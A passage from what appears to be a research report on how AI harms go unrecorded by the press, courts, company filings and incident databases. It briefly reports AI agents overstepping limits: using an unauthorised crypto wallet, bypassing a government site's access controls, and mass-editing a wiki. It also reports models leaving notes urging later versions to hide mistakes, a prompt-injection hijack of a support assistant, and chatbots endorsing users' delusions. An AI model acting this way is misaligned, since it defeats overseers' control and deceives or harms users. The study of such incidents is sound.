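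Counting suits instead of events would create further duplicates. In one case, a man who had used ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself, and both estates sued OpenAI. This single event harmed both a user and a third party. The mother's estate sued in state court and the son's in federal court, where a judge let the suit continue in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. The complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not evidence of eight separate events.

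### Arbitration, settlements and small losses

Many companies' terms of service contain an arbitration clause, in which customers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are usually closed, and the decisions rarely become public. A user who wins compensation this way may leave no record that a journalist or an editor could find.

Arbitration hides failures toward users more than other harms, because an arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted the terms. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi or a politician whose face appears in a deepfake has normally accepted no terms, so their claims can go to open court, while a similar claim by a passenger or a subscriber may not. Jiao and colleagues point out that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms, which may weaken the company's claim to arbitration, but that the child also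 often can't seek a remedy without an adult's help.

If a company reaches a confidential settlement before anyone files a complaint, the harm may never become public. A later settlement usually leaves the complaint available but ends the case before a trial can test its claims. Character.AI settled with the families after their accusations were public, so the incidents remained on record, but the settlement made a court less likely to examine internal documents showing why the chatbots behaved as they did. A coder would need those documents to decide whether to classify an engagement-seeking chatbot as a failure toward users or a conflict among parties.

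Small losses rarely lead even to a settlement. A user who loses an afternoon's work or $200 to a chatbot's mistake would spend more on a lawyer than they could recover. Some small losses still enter AIID by other routes. Atherton's descriptions don't mention a lawsuit over the D: drive that Google's Antigravity reportedly erased or the family photos that Claude Cowork allegedly deleted, but both losses were striking enough to make a good story.

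Class actions, in which one suit covers many people, are meant to solve this problem. They work best when a company has treated everyone the same way, for example by collecting their data without permission. Claims over wrong answers are harder to combine, because each user asked something different, relied on the answer to a different degree and lost a different amount. The small claims that lawyers can pool are therefore more likely to concern conflicts over a company's policy than ordinary failures toward users. Arbitration clauses also often forbid class actions.

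### Which user failures courts record

Of the 42 incidents that could count as user failures in AIID's May-to-July batch, at least 14 came from courts, comprising the 11 errors in court papers and the three chatbot suits. Without them, the upper limit for user failures would fall from 28 per cent of the batch to 21 per cent of the remaining incidents. This is good evidence against the claims that private user failures don't get recorded and that litigation mainly adds public controversies.

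Litigation over-represents some failures toward users. An error is much more likely to be recorded if an opponent has a reason to check it. The same is true if the error allegedly contributed to a death, the messages survive, and a wealthy company built the system. Suppose a chatbot invents the same precedent for two tenants. One cites it in court, where the landlord's lawyer looks it up, and the error may enter Charlotin's database. The other cites it in a letter, the landlord ignores it, and the tenant gives up a claim that might have succeeded. The second tenant's case will almost certainly never appear in any database, even though that tenant may have lost more.

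The same applies to advice about health and money that causes modest losses, and to dependence on a chatbot that does not end in a crisis. These users may not know the system was at fault, and those who do usually can't prove enough damage to interest a lawyer. A researcher can't recover their cases from court records, but can mark every entry whose earliest report concerns a lawsuit or a judge's decision, then count each kind of incident with and without those entries. If the user failures that remain after removing them are mostly deleted files and strange chatbot replies, the database probably contains very little about ordinary bad advice.

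## Checking what companies disclose

Companies know about many failures that never reach a journalist or a court, because they hold the chat logs, customer complaints and test results. They publish some of this information in financial filings, in replies to incidents and on their websites. These disclosures could help correct for how the press and the courts select incidents, but companies also have their own reasons for choosing what to reveal.

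### Risks that matter to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly businesses whose shares trade in the United States, must disclose their *material risks* in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. A company therefore has to warn about harm to a user or a stranger only if that harm could matter to its investors, for example through a lawsuit or lost sales. It can be held liable for misleading statements in these filings.

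In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested how often companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They took the 9,001 incidents they had merged from three databases and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident began, and whether it then disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. Both checks were possible for 1,901 incidents, which fell into four groups.

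| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before | Risk type disclosed after | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image by itself |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems kept collecting data from users under 18 |
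| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear spray, injuring workers |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. This result favors the companies, because even a very general warning counts as disclosure. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts in long conversations, the matching warning was "AI algorithms may be flawed."

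A company can also get credit without admitting that anything happened. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about security weaknesses connected with its AI. In April, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. Two weeks later, Meta revised its warning to say that users of AI agents were also at risk. The incident counts as covered even though the revised warning did not mention the hack.

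Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67 per cent of *system failures*, in which a system breaks down, gives false information or is compromised by an attack. They did so for only 2 per cent of *social system harms*, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power.

A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms. They actually warned of 62 per cent and 1 per cent. Because companies warned of system failures only slightly more often than chance predicts, the gap between the two categories comes mainly from how rarely they warned of harm to society.

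### Incidents that drop out before the comparison

The 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to filings are a very uneven sample of the 9,001. Malicious use accounts for 43 per cent of all the incidents but only 8 per cent of the matched ones, while the share of system-safety failures is 13 per cent overall and 30 per cent among the matched ones. These percentages imply that the researchers matched about half of the system-safety incidents but only about 4 per cent of the malicious ones.

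Most of the malicious incidents dropped out because nobody responsible for them files with the SEC. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents, the researchers could identify no company that had provided or deployed the system. Anonymous deepfake scams drop out this way, while companies that make cars or search engines are often publicly traded and so have to file.

Disclosure was much better for the conflicts included in the comparison. Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 58 per cent of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, not far below the figure for system failures. Cyberattacks were also among the best-disclosed types. So filings contain little about scams mainly because of who has to file, and less because companies avoid the subject.

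This selection skews filings toward system failures, the opposite of the bias people often attribute to the news. A researcher who sampled AI harms from filings would find many malfunctioning products and few scams. If news-based databases contain mostly conflicts and filings mostly malfunctions, researchers can't treat either proportion as the true one.

Besides failures toward users, however, system failures include bystander accidents, such as a Tesla on Autopilot crashing into five police officers, and conflicts, such as the hack of Instagram accounts. The comparison also leaves out many failures toward chatbot users because it excludes companies not registered with the SEC. The researchers linked one of these, OpenAI, to more incidents than any registered company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

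### Whom the warnings describe

A company that warns about a malfunction may not mention the people who could be hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues examined the warnings for the 951 incidents whose risk type a company had disclosed before or after the event. For 525 of them, at least one passage mentioned harm to somebody outside the company. For 365, the passages mentioned only harm to the company, which might face fines, lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

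Warnings that named only the company as the party harmed were most common for the kinds of risk that include many failures toward users. They made up 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving system safety and 35 of the 38 involving human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance and unsafe use. They made up only 85 of the 530 involving other types of risk. A filing can therefore show that a company expected its product to fail without showing whether it expected users, bystanders or only shareholders to be harmed.

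Chatbot dependence is especially hard to find in filings. Tesla warned investors about the risks of its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of overreliance on their chatbots. Filings therefore do little to make up for cases that the press and courts miss.

The filings also don't give a reliable picture of trends. The share of incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but companies had not necessarily learned from their own failures. Companies began disclosing a type of AI risk on 972 occasions, and only 6 per cent of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies began at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. A count of AI warnings would mostly measure how worried companies had become about AI in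 general.

### General warnings and specific incidents

Very few companies tell investors about particular incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. A slightly earlier study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), reached a similar figure by a different method. It matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the relevant company's filings for the 12 months after each incident.

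Companies specifically described four of the 307 incidents (1.3 per cent). For another three, they mentioned only a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, they gave general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing related. Only 84 of the 278 warnings matched both the technology and the harm. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents to check whether their keyword searches had missed anything, and found no further disclosures.

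The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Allmendinger and colleagues found disclosure for about half of the incidents because they counted general warnings about a type of risk. When both teams looked for mentions of the incident itself, they found them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Money and legal trouble seem to explain many of the exceptions. Zillow, an American property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment related to the restructuring of Cruise, its robotaxi business. Zillow was harmed by a system it used itself, so this was a failure toward a user, and its shareholders had good reason to care about it.

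Ordinary users rarely cause losses on that scale. Chincholikar and Chawla's sample included 57 errors by generative AI and 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and companies disclosed none of them specifically. A wrong answer from a chatbot may seriously harm the person who relied on it, yet cause too small a loss to matter to Alphabet's investors.

Both studies began with incidents already in public databases, so they can show how rarely companies confirm those incidents, but not whether filings disclose incidents missing from the databases. To find out, a researcher would have to list every specific AI failure that companies admitted in their filings and then look for each one in the databases.

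### What AIID's response tag records

Since 2023, AIID's editors have tagged some reports as *responses*, which the database defines as official public statements from those allegedly responsible for building or deploying the system. *From Incidents to Insights* found that about 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not fit this definition, so the tag is an unreliable way to find incidents that companies have acknowledged.

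The paper counts official responses as 5 of 163 tagged reports in one place and 5 of 64 in another. The total of 163 is almost certainly right because it fits the paper's percentages. It is 3.4 per cent of the 4,743 reports in the study, and 5 of 163 leaves 97 per cent that were not official responses, whereas 5 of 64 would leave 92 per cent.

Most of the other tagged reports recorded either reactions from people not responsible for the incident or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company. One incident, in which fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, had 21 tagged reports. These reports covered what parents, the school, the police and legislators did, although nobody had identified who made the pictures.

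These tags would mislead a researcher who used them to compare kinds of harm. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 29 per cent of the 48 incidents with a response, about three times the share in the whole database. Most incidents in which both are unknown involve deepfakes, so a researcher who took the tags literally would conclude that makers of deepfakes are unusually willing to respond to incidents.

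The few official responses concerned failures that the companies could hardly have denied. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter, and a report from a security company whose robot collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The researchers found that the companies expressed an intention to learn but explained very little about what they would change. The tag therefore adds almost no information about failures that companies knew about but the public did not.

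### OpenAI's reports about its own agents

Some companies publish incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI released a framework for reporting *misalignment*, which includes cases where a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. It published the first six reports alongside the framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

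These reports contain cases that outsiders would probably never have found. In one, a model made a payment to complete a task, using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds. Both incidents took place in June, but OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September, so even a company that wants to report its failures may do so months late.

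The reports also contain details that help with classification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident databases built on public information usually lack an agent's reasoning and activity logs. In the wallet case, the model's written reasoning includes a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". The testers had not told the model to take the money. If they had, the case would have been a conflict between them and the wallet's owner, whereas a payment they did not want looks like a bystander accident.

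Few of the published cases are clear failures toward users. In the closest case, a model invented earnings figures for a California county after it failed to find the real ones. But OpenAI's reports cover training and testing as well as normal use, and a test may have no real user relying on the answer. In other reports, models left notes that encouraged later versions of themselves to hide mistakes, which harmed nobody directly. AIID might reject such cases for lack of harm or near harm.

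OpenAI decides what to publish, and it has left out incidents before. Its agents had been active since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

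OpenAI said it had omitted the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. AIID's editors follow a similar rule for deepfake campaigns, but here OpenAI judges which of its own failures are similar enough to omit.

Outsiders soon found more traces of the same agents, according to Fortune (2026), on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and on text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that earlier incidents had gone further than first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A company's first account may therefore understate how many incidents occurred and how many people they affected.

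### How openness raises a company's own count

A company that publishes its failures can look more dangerous than one that hides them. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents described in enough detail to include in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the company's published documents about its models and their tests, and three came from an OpenAI blog post.

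Anthropic had published detailed cases in easily searched documents, while most other companies had apparently published nothing METR could use, so the seven-to-one ratio does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often. If OpenAI's 19 later reports were added to the same list, and none duplicated the earlier three, the two companies would be about level. That change would come from OpenAI's publishing policy, regardless of what its agents had done in the meantime.

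Openness can also raise a company's count in the general databases. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) is an AIM entry based on the company's admission that hidden instructions could hijack its agents. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is an AIM entry based on its warning about future models. AIM labels both as hazards, so excluding hazards from the count would remove them. The AIID entry based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts would remain, even though other chatbot companies may have had similar cases.

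Disclosure can raise the share of either user failures or conflicts in incident counts, depending on what a company looks for. A company that searches its chat logs for signs of distress will mostly find possible failures toward users, while one that searches for criminals among its customers will mostly find conflicts. A researcher can limit this effect by keeping separate lists of incidents that only the company has revealed and incidents that outsiders found, and by comparing companies only on the second list.

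Companies would be penalized less for disclosing incidents if they could report them confidentially. Companies anonymously shared two of the incidents in METR's collection. In 2025 MITRE, an American research non-profit, launched a site where companies can report AI incidents in confidence, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The site's questions cover malicious acts such as tampering with models and voice cloning, so its reports will probably skew toward conflicts in which the company is a victim. Researchers could use the reports to correct the public record only if they had access to them.

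### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could produce a more even record than voluntary disclosure, since a company would have to report incidents that embarrassed it. But the existing duties are narrow and do not require anyone to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026 and found that they did not cover most AI in use around the world.

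| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the reports | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
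| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar events to SB 53 | New York State | No |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act's duties begin in 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Before treating a lack of Article 73 reports as evidence, a researcher should check when the duty takes effect for the systems in question.

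The EU rules could capture some of the failures toward users that the press misses. A code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If a chatbot contributed to a user's death and its maker knew, the authorities might learn of the case long before a family sued, though the public might never hear of it. Mengesha and colleagues say that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to combine them.

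Reports filed under Article 73 would probably cover a different mix of incidents. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, so many reports would concern bystander accidents or conflicts. Adding them to a database would not necessarily raise its share of failures toward users, even though they would come from companies instead of journalists.

Reports under the two American state laws would be even less useful for studying everyday failures. The laws cover events such as a catastrophe, the theft of model files or a system escaping its developer's control. A chatbot giving one patient harmful advice would probably not qualify, and neither would a scammer using a cloned voice. Developers are building these reporting duties into their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes external reporting in its plans for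 critical safety incidents. But even if the number of such reports became public, it would be almost no help in judging whether failures toward users or conflicts among parties are more common.

Some events fall outside all of these duties. The Next Web notes that agents posting on a dormant wiki do not fit clearly into the EU code's categories, because there may be no security breach and no measurable harm. OpenAI has also pointed to the lack of an agreed standard. This gap does not explain the company's silence about the wiki, since it could have published voluntarily, but it does mean that regulators may have no record of similar incidents elsewhere.

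The SEC could require companies to tell investors more, although it has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents in a rule modeled on its 2023 cybersecurity rule. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company has to correct for many customers. Such a rule would probably make filings a better record of large failures toward users, but they would still omit deepfake scams with no identifiable company behind them.

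## Estimating the user failures that no database records

Researchers can't count harms that no journalist, court or company has described, but they can sometimes estimate their number. If they know how many people use chatbots, how often users raise a dangerous subject and how often the chatbot then answers badly, they can multiply the three figures and compare the result with the number of database entries.

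Mengesha and colleagues estimated that a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with American users in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. They had also searched AIID and AIM for such conversations. Their estimate is the best available for a private failure toward users, mainly because OpenAI had published figures on the subject.

### How the self-harm estimate works

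The calculation starts with the number of Americans who use chatbots each week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18 per cent of them were in the United States. To include other chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main generative AI sites, which fell from about 75 per cent to about 60 per cent. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million American users a week. By December 2025 the figure is about 243 million. They estimated the missing months by drawing straight lines between the known figures.

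OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 51,000 of the 34 million American users in a week of January 2024, and about 365,000 of the 243 million in a week of December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted one such conversation a week for each of these people, and so estimated exposure at about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

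Based on OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that the chatbot answered badly in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October to December, after OpenAI updated the model. At 60 per cent, 4 million conversations include 2.4 million harmful ones. The changing rates for 2025 give about 4 million harmful conversations out of 12 million.

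| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a harmful answer | 60% | about a third | × 0.57 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues print this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8 and would mean that harm per conversation had risen. Their stated result, 0.55, and their conclusion show that they meant 1.7/3.

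### How far to trust it

The fall in harm per conversation follows from the assumed rates of bad answers. The calculation multiplies exposure by the assumed rate to get harm, so dividing harm by exposure just returns the average assumed rate. The user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets in that average. The calculation therefore shows that chatbots became safer per conversation only if OpenAI's tests reflect how chatbots behave in ordinary use.

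The assumed rate of 60 per cent is probably much too high for a typical conversation. OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the true rates were a tenth of the assumed ones, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The ratio between the two years would stay the same, so Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than totals.

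OpenAI's standard for a bad answer is also broader than the harm that Mengesha and colleagues wanted to count. The company marks an answer as undesired unless it fully complies with guidelines that set several conditions, so an answer might discourage suicide and still fail. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

The 0.15 per cent figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI published it in October 2025, but the estimate applies it to every month since January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots and may have used them differently. The figure covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who hint at suicidal thoughts. But it may also include people who were not at risk because, as OpenAI points out, even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 1,000 in every million users show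 these signs, a detector might catch 900 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would flag 999 people by mistake, so more than half of the people it flagged would not have shown these signs.

Extending one company's figures to the whole industry adds further uncertainty. By May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Character.AI has far fewer users, but its rate of harmful answers could be much higher than ChatGPT's. Its characters tend to agree with whatever the user says and are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the well-known suicide cases. The weekly total of 243 million users also seems too high. It would be about seven in ten US residents of all ages, so it almost certainly counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. This double counting affects an estimate of conversations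 less than an estimate of people.

The yearly totals also don't show that the estimated number of harmful conversations rose and then fell during 2025. If American use grew in a straight line that year, the same assumptions imply about 3.3 million harmful conversations from January to July, half a million in August and September, and fewer than 400,000 in the last three months. The monthly number would have peaked at more than 600,000 in July and fallen to about 130,000 by December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when there were a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise that reverses within a year. Their estimate is not evidence that harmful conversations were still increasing at the end of 2025, because its assumptions imply that they were decreasing.

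Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. The simulation gave a 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, 32 per cent to no clear conclusion, and 10 per cent to a rise in both.

### Comparing conversations with entries

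Dividing the conversations by the entries suggests one AIID entry for every 1.2 million harmful conversations in 2024 and one for about every 330,000 in 2025. These ratios don't measure the chance that AIID records a harmful conversation, because half of the 2025 entries don't concern individual people and most of the conversations presumably didn't end in an injury.

It would be fairer to compare the six individual cases with the number of Americans who were injured or died after such a conversation, but nobody knows that number. If one in 100,000 of the 4 million conversations in 2025 ended that way, there were 40 cases and AIID recorded 15 per cent of them. If it was one in 1,000, there were 4,000 cases and AIID recorded 0.15 per cent. Both rates are invented, but they show that, with the same estimate of conversations, AIID's record of the worst outcomes could be fairly good or very poor.

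Between the two years, AIID's individual cases tripled, from two to six, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7 times. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. It could also mean that families, lawyers and journalists had become more likely to connect a death with a chatbot, in which case the entries exaggerate how fast the harm grew.

### Signs of mania and emotional dependence

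OpenAI published similar figures for two other kinds of sensitive conversation. The test results in the table are the share of answers that followed the company's guidelines in deliberately difficult conversations. The last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much less often its models broke those guidelines in real use after the update.

| Signs in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Test result, earlier GPT-5 | Test result, updated GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant answers |
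|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 80% |

Of 850 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is about 1.3 million people worldwide and 0.07 per cent is about 600,000. The groups overlap because one person can show several of these signs.

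Many of these people did not experience a failure. Someone with symptoms of mania may ask ChatGPT for help and get a good answer. Estimating the number of failures would require knowing how often ChatGPT gave bad answers in ordinary use, but OpenAI gives only the percentage by which bad answers fell. A 65 per cent fall could mean a drop from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

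With emotional reliance, the attachment itself may be the harm, even if every answer is kind and accurate. It develops slowly and rarely produces an event that journalists can report or lawyers can sue over. OpenAI's figures suggest that it is about as common among ChatGPT's users as explicit talk of suicide. They don't show how many of the 1.3 million neglected their friends or work as a result, or how many were already lonely and found the chatbot a comfort.

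### Failures that users never mention

Researchers can find unreported failures by reading conversations. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published. Claude found some kind of failure in 63 per cent of the conversations. In 79 per cent of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12 per cent of the failures were clearly visible, and the remaining 9 per cent were mixed.

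Potts and Sudhof call one common pattern the confidence trap, in which the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Another was the silent mismatch, in which the chatbot answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant. The most common was the walkaway, in which the user abruptly leaves.

The 79 per cent figure for invisible failures is partly due to short conversations. In 63 per cent of the sample, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, Potts and Sudhof found that the figure was 50 per cent. The 94 per cent agreement between the two models tested may also overstate how certain the labels are, because both models worked from the same short report of warning signs in each conversation. When they labelled the conversations directly, agreement was 86 per cent.

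These conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve models that are now very old. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, failures were much rarer, but users would still have had no obvious reason to object to most of them. Potts and Sudhof did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. A poem in the wrong style and a wrong dose of medicine could both count as failures, and most failures in the sample were probably closer in seriousness to the poem.

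*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious failures in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It used a privacy-preserving tool to assess whether each conversation could lead the user to false beliefs about reality, or to judgements and actions that went against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in total. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

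In most cases the researchers could see only the potential for harm, because the conversation ended before the user acted. But they found that some users had adopted conspiracy theories Claude endorsed and then acted on them. Others had sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are clear failures toward users, but hardly any would attract news coverage or lead to a court case.

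Logs therefore come closest to a direct count of private failures. But they cover one service at a time, and for most services only the company can read them. They also don't record what happens after the user closes the window. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied Claude on a scale no outsider could match, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations.

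### Surveys and complaints

Researchers can survey people about what happened after they talked to a chatbot, but the surveys that Mengesha and colleagues drew on covered how people use chatbots, not how often chatbots have failed them. In a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, an American investor in digital health, 32 per cent of adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as a year earlier. About 72 per cent of those users had turned to ChatGPT, and only 15 per cent to a product from a healthcare provider. In another survey, 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12 per cent used them for emotional support. These results help researchers estimate exposure, but they need another source for the rate of harm.

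A survey that asked directly about harm would be most useful for common, moderate failures, such as money or work lost because of a wrong answer. It would be less useful for rare ones. If a chatbot had seriously injured one adult in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 adults would most likely find nobody who had been injured. But if 1 per cent of the uninjured respondents ticked the wrong box by mistake, the survey would record about 20 injuries that never happened. It would also miss people who had died and people who never realised that the chatbot was wrong.

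Consumer complaints depend even more on the user noticing the failure. Potts and Sudhof found that users clearly signalled a problem in only 12 per cent of failed conversations, although objecting there takes a few seconds. Formal complaints take more effort, so they must be rarer still.

Satisfaction ratings can even be higher when a chatbot fails its user. When Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from Claude's users, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to harm the user's judgement received more approval than average. A user may be pleased with a chatbot that has just confirmed their delusion. A company that looked for failures among its unhappy customers would miss these cases, and so would a regulator that relied on the company's complaint files.

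Insurance claims are a related source, and they usually involve a measurable loss. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the risk from AI agents now sits in existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. If an agent deletes a company's database, the insurer may file the claim as an ordinary computer failure. The report proposes a shared incident database that would combine public cases with insurers' private records. That would improve the record of business losses, but a person who loses family photographs probably has no policy that covers them.

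### Testing chatbots with voters' questions

In an *audit*, researchers put the same questions to several chatbots and check the answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots in June 2026, ahead of the American midterm elections. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five loaded questions based on false claims. They asked each chatbot every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

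Twenty-nine per cent of the English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 12 per cent of the answers, or about 108 out of 900, could seriously mislead a voter. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, at 89 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Meta's chatbot. Across all six chatbots, 55 per cent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent in English, and 18 per cent of the Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate.

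Researchers can use audits to find errors that users would never notice, because the researchers already know the right answers. Audits also allow fair comparisons between chatbots, which complaints and news stories do not. But nobody in this test lost a vote, and the audit doesn't show how many people ask such questions, how many check the answers, or how many would still have voted successfully because a poster or a relative corrected the mistake. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, recent surveys suggest that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly use chatbots for political information.

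The error rates may not apply to the country as a whole either. The researchers chose states with recent changes to voting rules, lawsuits or past controversies, where chatbots were more likely to be wrong. They asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently. They also accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the products that voters use.

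The severity of a wrong answer about voting depends on the error. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that a voter who receives a deadline from the wrong year or state can miss the real one. That loss could qualify for AIID but would almost never reach it.

### Posts about misbehaving agents

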